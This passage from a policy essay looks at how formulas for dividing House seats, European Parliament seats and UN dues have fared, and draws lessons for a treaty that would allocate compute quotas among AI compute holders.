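For more than a century, Congress mostly avoided taking seats away from states by enlarging the House. The House grew from 105 seats after the 1790 census to 433 after the 1910 census, according to *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment* (Napolio and Jenkins, 2023). After the 1920 census, Congress would have had to add another 60 seats to keep every state from losing any, and the chamber had already run out of room for individual desks.

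After the 1920 census, eleven states would have lost at least one seat in the US House unless the House was enlarged. Their members tended to vote against reapportionment, and some members disputed the accuracy of the census. Congress never reallocated seats on the 1920 figures, so the old distribution stayed in place by default, which suited the shrinking rural states. In that decade, 15 per cent of the House's recorded votes had margins smaller than the number of seats that should have moved between states.

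In June 1929 Congress fixed the House at 435 seats and instructed the Department of Commerce to reallocate them by formula after each census. Under a later law, the U.S. Census Bureau says, the result stands "unless Congress intervenes". A state due to lose seats could once keep them by helping to block an agreement, but now it needs a majority for a different result. Making changes take effect without a new agreement is probably the main advantage a formula could offer a compute regime, where the holders that built early would otherwise gain from every delay.

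Congress passed the law before the 1930 census, when members didn't yet know the exact results. They could guess what the census would show, though, because the cities had been growing for decades. After allowing for party and other differences, Napolio and Jenkins found that members from states that would have lost seats on the 1920 figures were about 64 percentage points less likely to back the final bill than members from states that would have gained. The votes therefore give little support to the theory that people accept a formula more easily when they can't tell who will win.

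A concession seems to have helped the bill more than uncertainty did. Edward Fenn, who had introduced the bill, removed a requirement that state legislatures draw compact districts with roughly equal populations. A member whose state was losing a seat could now hope that friendly state legislators would draw him a safe district. Much of the fight over representation then moved to the states, and limits on how they drew districts returned only in the 1960s, through Supreme Court decisions.

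Compute holders could make similar guesses. American negotiators, for example, would know that an income formula would reduce their share at the first update, but they would know much less about the fourth or fifth. A treaty could therefore start close to present holdings and phase the formula in, as Canada and the United States did with their fish stocks. But the parties would see who had lost after each update, and a compute holder could then leave the agreement, whereas Vermont couldn't leave the United States just because it was due to lose a seat.

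### A formula that Europe didn't adopt

In 2011 a committee of the European Parliament asked seven mathematicians and a political scientist for a formula that would end the "political bartering" over the Parliament's seats. They met in Cambridge and agreed on one (Grimmett 2011, *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*). Each country would get five seats plus a share of the rest in proportion to its population, with fractions rounded up and a maximum of 96 seats in total.

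Based on populations at the time, the formula would have taken seats from 16 of the 27 member states and given seats to only six. Portugal, the Czech Republic and Hungary would each have lost four of their 22 seats, while France would have gained eleven. The committee shelved the idea. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) describes the losses of middle-sized states as a "major political obstacle" to the formula. Since the governments have to agree unanimously on the distribution, any one of the 16 could have blocked it.

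The European Parliament still had no permanent method for allocating its seats in February 2024, according to Verfassungsblog's *In Search of a Methodical Approach to Seat Apportionment* (2024). It was considering three new formulas, one of which would have moved only seven of 751 seats from the distribution already agreed for 2024–2029. At a workshop, members urged the experts to agree on one proposal, which would have spared the politicians the choice.

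This suggests that negotiators should put a compute formula in the original treaty. If they first agreed on shares and promised to find a formula later, each government would compare every proposed formula with the share it already had. Governments would still make some comparison of this kind at signing, because countries already have data centres, but none would yet have a treaty right to a particular percentage.

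### Organisations that borrow the UN scale

Some international bodies use the UN's assessment rates to divide their own budgets. This comes close to pure indexation because the General Assembly has already negotiated the formula.

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, uses the UN scale to set its members' contributions. When members adopted their budget for 2025 and 2026, the new scale wasn't ready, so they used the old one and added a footnote saying that the new rates would apply once released. Governments received a table with the updated rates less than six weeks after the General Assembly adopted the scale, according to the convention secretariat's *Core Programme Budget of the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2025). The members didn't have to meet again to approve the new rates.

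The secretariat had to adjust the rates because the United States isn't a member of the convention and the European Union pays 2.5 per cent as a member in its own right. Most countries' rates are about 30 per cent higher than at the UN. Germany's, for example, is 7.411 per cent instead of 5.692. China's rises from 20.004 per cent to the ceiling of 22. By a rough calculation, it would be about 25 per cent without the ceiling, so China now benefits from a limit that the United States won in 2000.

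The sums are small, with China owing about $3.1 million for 2025. A compute regime couldn't copy the UN's table, because the table divides a bill. But it could use the UN's income and population figures and leave most arguments about those figures to the bodies that already debate them.

The World Health Organization (WHO) also uses the UN scale, where the new rates coincided with a plan to raise every WHO member's dues by 20 per cent. Together, the two changes would raise China's bill from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. The new rate alone would add about $27 million. The 20 per cent increase would then add another $23 million, compared with $17.5 million at China's old rate.

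A government that can't bargain over its share has good reason to bargain over the total. At a meeting of the WHO's executive board in February 2025, China was one of only two countries to oppose the 20 per cent increase. Its new assessment rate may not have been the reason, since its delegate cited the weak world economy and referred to a position China had stated before.

In a compute regime, holders that were losing share would argue for a higher cap, much as Congress kept enlarging the House so that no state lost a seat. In the example, C keeps its old quota in the second cycle only if the cap rises by about 10 per cent. If the cap is meant for safety, pressure to raise it could be worse than an argument about shares.

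The WHO is also an example of what can happen when rates lag behind economies. President Trump had long complained that China paid too little for its size, and when he returned to office in January 2025 he gave this as one reason for leaving the organisation. The General Assembly had adopted a higher rate for China less than four weeks earlier. Trump might have left anyway, but the old rate had supported his complaint for years.

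### Bargaining over settings and statistics

One objection to indexation is that countries will bargain over the formula's settings and data instead of over their shares. Weaver found that automatic triggers often politicise statistics and make policy harmfully rigid.

An index can hide political judgements. The consumer price indexes that governments use to adjust pensions and wages depend on judgements about which goods count and what people need for a decent life, even though they look purely technical. *The Hidden Politics of Affordability* (Grewal, Reddy and Shah, 2026) argues that this discretion is unavoidable, and that it became less visible in the United States as professional economists presented the index as neutral, a change that big business favoured. A standard unit of compute would involve similar judgements, such as how much weight to give China's H20 chips, and few people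 outside the industry would notice them.

Bargaining at the UN has shifted to the formula's settings and data, but there is also less of it. Delegates have kept the same method for nine scales, and the countries whose exchange rates the experts replaced in the last round pay less than half a per cent of the budget. A compute formula could probably keep disputes over data about as limited if it used population and income, but probably not if it used chips, because the largest chip holders would also have the most disputed figures.

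The economist Jeffrey Frankel sees adjustable settings as an advantage. His *An Elaborated Proposal for Global Climate Policy Architecture* (2009) sets out formulas that limit every country's carbon emissions through 2100. At first, poorer countries would only have to keep their emissions on their projected path. Later, their cuts would depend on their income and how late they had started, and all countries would gradually move towards equal emissions per person. If the cost to one country seemed too high, negotiators could change a setting "without having to abandon the entire formulas framework".

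But that gives every country a reason to claim that its costs are too high. In a summary of an earlier version of Frankel's plan, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that some countries may see a formula only as a starting point for negotiations. Members of the International Monetary Fund treat their quota formula as a guide and negotiate the actual quotas. They generally want larger ones, which bring more votes and access to larger loans. A starting point can still be useful because a country that asks for far more than the formula gives has to explain why, but countries would still bargain over each share.

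### How much is at stake

The UN formula may have lasted because so little money depends on it. One per cent of the UN's 2026 budget is $34.5 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware, and one per cent of that is about $7.25 billion, or 210 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the $725 billion includes buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI, and a compute quota would only permit such spending, not pay for it. But even if the figure were ten times too high, one per cent of compute would be worth far more than one per cent of the UN budget.

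Frankel assumes that no country will accept emission limits that it expects to cost more than 1 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) over the century, or keep to limits that cost more than 5 per cent in any one period. American dues to the UN's regular budget are less than 0.003 per cent of the country's GDP, while the four companies' planned investment is equivalent to more than 2 per cent. A strict compute cap could therefore come much closer than UN dues to the cost at which Frankel assumes governments would reject or abandon limits. Fear of falling behind a rival might make them do so at a lower cost.

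High stakes would also make open renegotiation harder, so they don't by themselves count against a formula. The House formula has lasted for almost a century although states care a great deal about their seats. But American states are subject to federal law and can't withdraw. Enforcement is weak at the UN, but the stakes there are low. A compute treaty would probably have high stakes and weak enforcement, and we can't infer from either case how a formula would fare under those conditions.

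### Unpaid dues and breached quotas

A compute holder could reject its share by exceeding it, which would do a different kind of harm from a UN member rejecting its assessment rate by not paying.

Unpaid dues harm the UN slowly and visibly. Members owed the UN $760 million at the end of 2024. Eleven months later, they had paid only $51 million of that and owed another $877 million for 2025, according to figures that IISD reported. The UN is abolishing 2,900 posts under its 2026 budget, partly because of its financial troubles. The harm falls mainly on its staff and the people who depend on its programmes. If the money arrives late, the UN can resume much of the work.

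Breaching a quota would mainly harm the other holders, who accepted limits because their rivals did. The harm could happen within months, and inspectors might discover the breach only afterwards. Suppose a holder with a quota of 200 units a year runs its machines at a rate of 300 units a year for three months, using 75 units instead of 50. The other holders could deduct the extra 25 from its next quota, but it would still have any AI model trained in those three months and could copy the model to other computers.

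Because so few factories make advanced chips, the governments that control those factories could stop deliveries to a compute holder that had broken the rules. The UN has no equivalent remedy. Stopping deliveries would limit the holder's growth but leave its existing machines running.

The other holders might also decide to exceed their quotas. Frankel expects something similar in climate agreements, where one major country's departure would discourage the rest and might make the whole system unravel. Most UN members kept paying in 2026 despite the American debt, presumably because their dues still helped keep a useful organisation running. But a holder that kept to its compute quota while a rival ignored its own would gain much less from its restraint. Inspectors would therefore have to find breaches before a training run was complete, because a formula for shares cannot detect them.

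### What to fix and what to update

Negotiators could reduce the bargaining further by deciding in advance which parts of the formula should change and who may change them.

The parties should fix the measures, weights and ceiling in the treaty, because a quota holder could propose changing any of them mainly to hurt a rival. If the formula takes present compute into account, they should also fix a base year that has already passed, as Frankel does by measuring long-run targets against 1990 emissions.

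Negotiators should test the formula for sudden jumps before signing. For the European Parliament, the Cambridge group considered giving each country a base of six seats plus more in proportion to population, rounded to the nearest whole number. It found that Malta, with about 413,000 people, would have gained a seat if its population had grown by only 8,000, so it chose a base of five seats and upward rounding instead. A compute formula with a UN-style income threshold would fail this test because a country's quota would jump when its income crossed the threshold.

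The shares should update automatically from income and population data and take effect without a vote. Kamin's *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, a study of how the US Congress can keep laws up to date, recommends automatic adjustments because they are quick and predictable. But they can't deal with every kind of new information, and Kamin gives the example of new research on how strongly the climate responds to carbon emissions. In AI, the equivalent might be a training method that needs only a tenth of the compute. The income data wouldn't reflect it, so a committee would have to judge what it meant for the cap.

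Kamin also discusses carbon markets in which the government automatically issues more permits when permit prices rise above expectations. A similar rule would loosen a compute cap meant to limit dangerous training just when developers most wanted to train. The parties should therefore decide on the cap separately, even when holders with shrinking shares press them to raise it.

The formula will still become outdated in ways that nobody foresaw. In 1983 Congress passed reforms meant to keep the American pension system solvent for at least 75 years, but by 2015 officials projected that it would stay solvent for less than 20 more years. Kamin suggests provisions that prompt legislators to act, including laws that expire. For compute shares, an expiry date would be risky, because each holder could refuse to renew the formula until it got a better share. A scheduled review during which the old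 formula stayed in force would be safer.

An independent statistical body should certify the data and publish the new shares, as the biodiversity secretariat does with its table. Holders should be able to appeal against errors by a fixed date, but no official should rule on figures from their own country. This body would have more power than the UN's experts, who can only advise. Governments will accept that more readily if it mostly uses figures that other organisations have already published.

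The parties also have to decide how large a majority is needed to reopen the formula. If a simple majority of holders could do it, B, C and D could outvote A, lower the ceiling to 30 per cent and drive A out. If every holder had to agree, a badly outdated formula could stay in place indefinitely. One compromise is to require the votes of two thirds of the holders, who together hold two thirds of the shares.

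In the example, this rule would block both deals the holders might make. A and B could not raise the weight and the ceiling at the expense of C and D, because they are only two of the four holders. B, C and D could not lower the weight and the ceiling at A's expense, because they have only 60 per cent of the shares. A could veto any change, but it would need two others to agree to stop the weight of base-year compute from falling on schedule, and D would certainly refuse.
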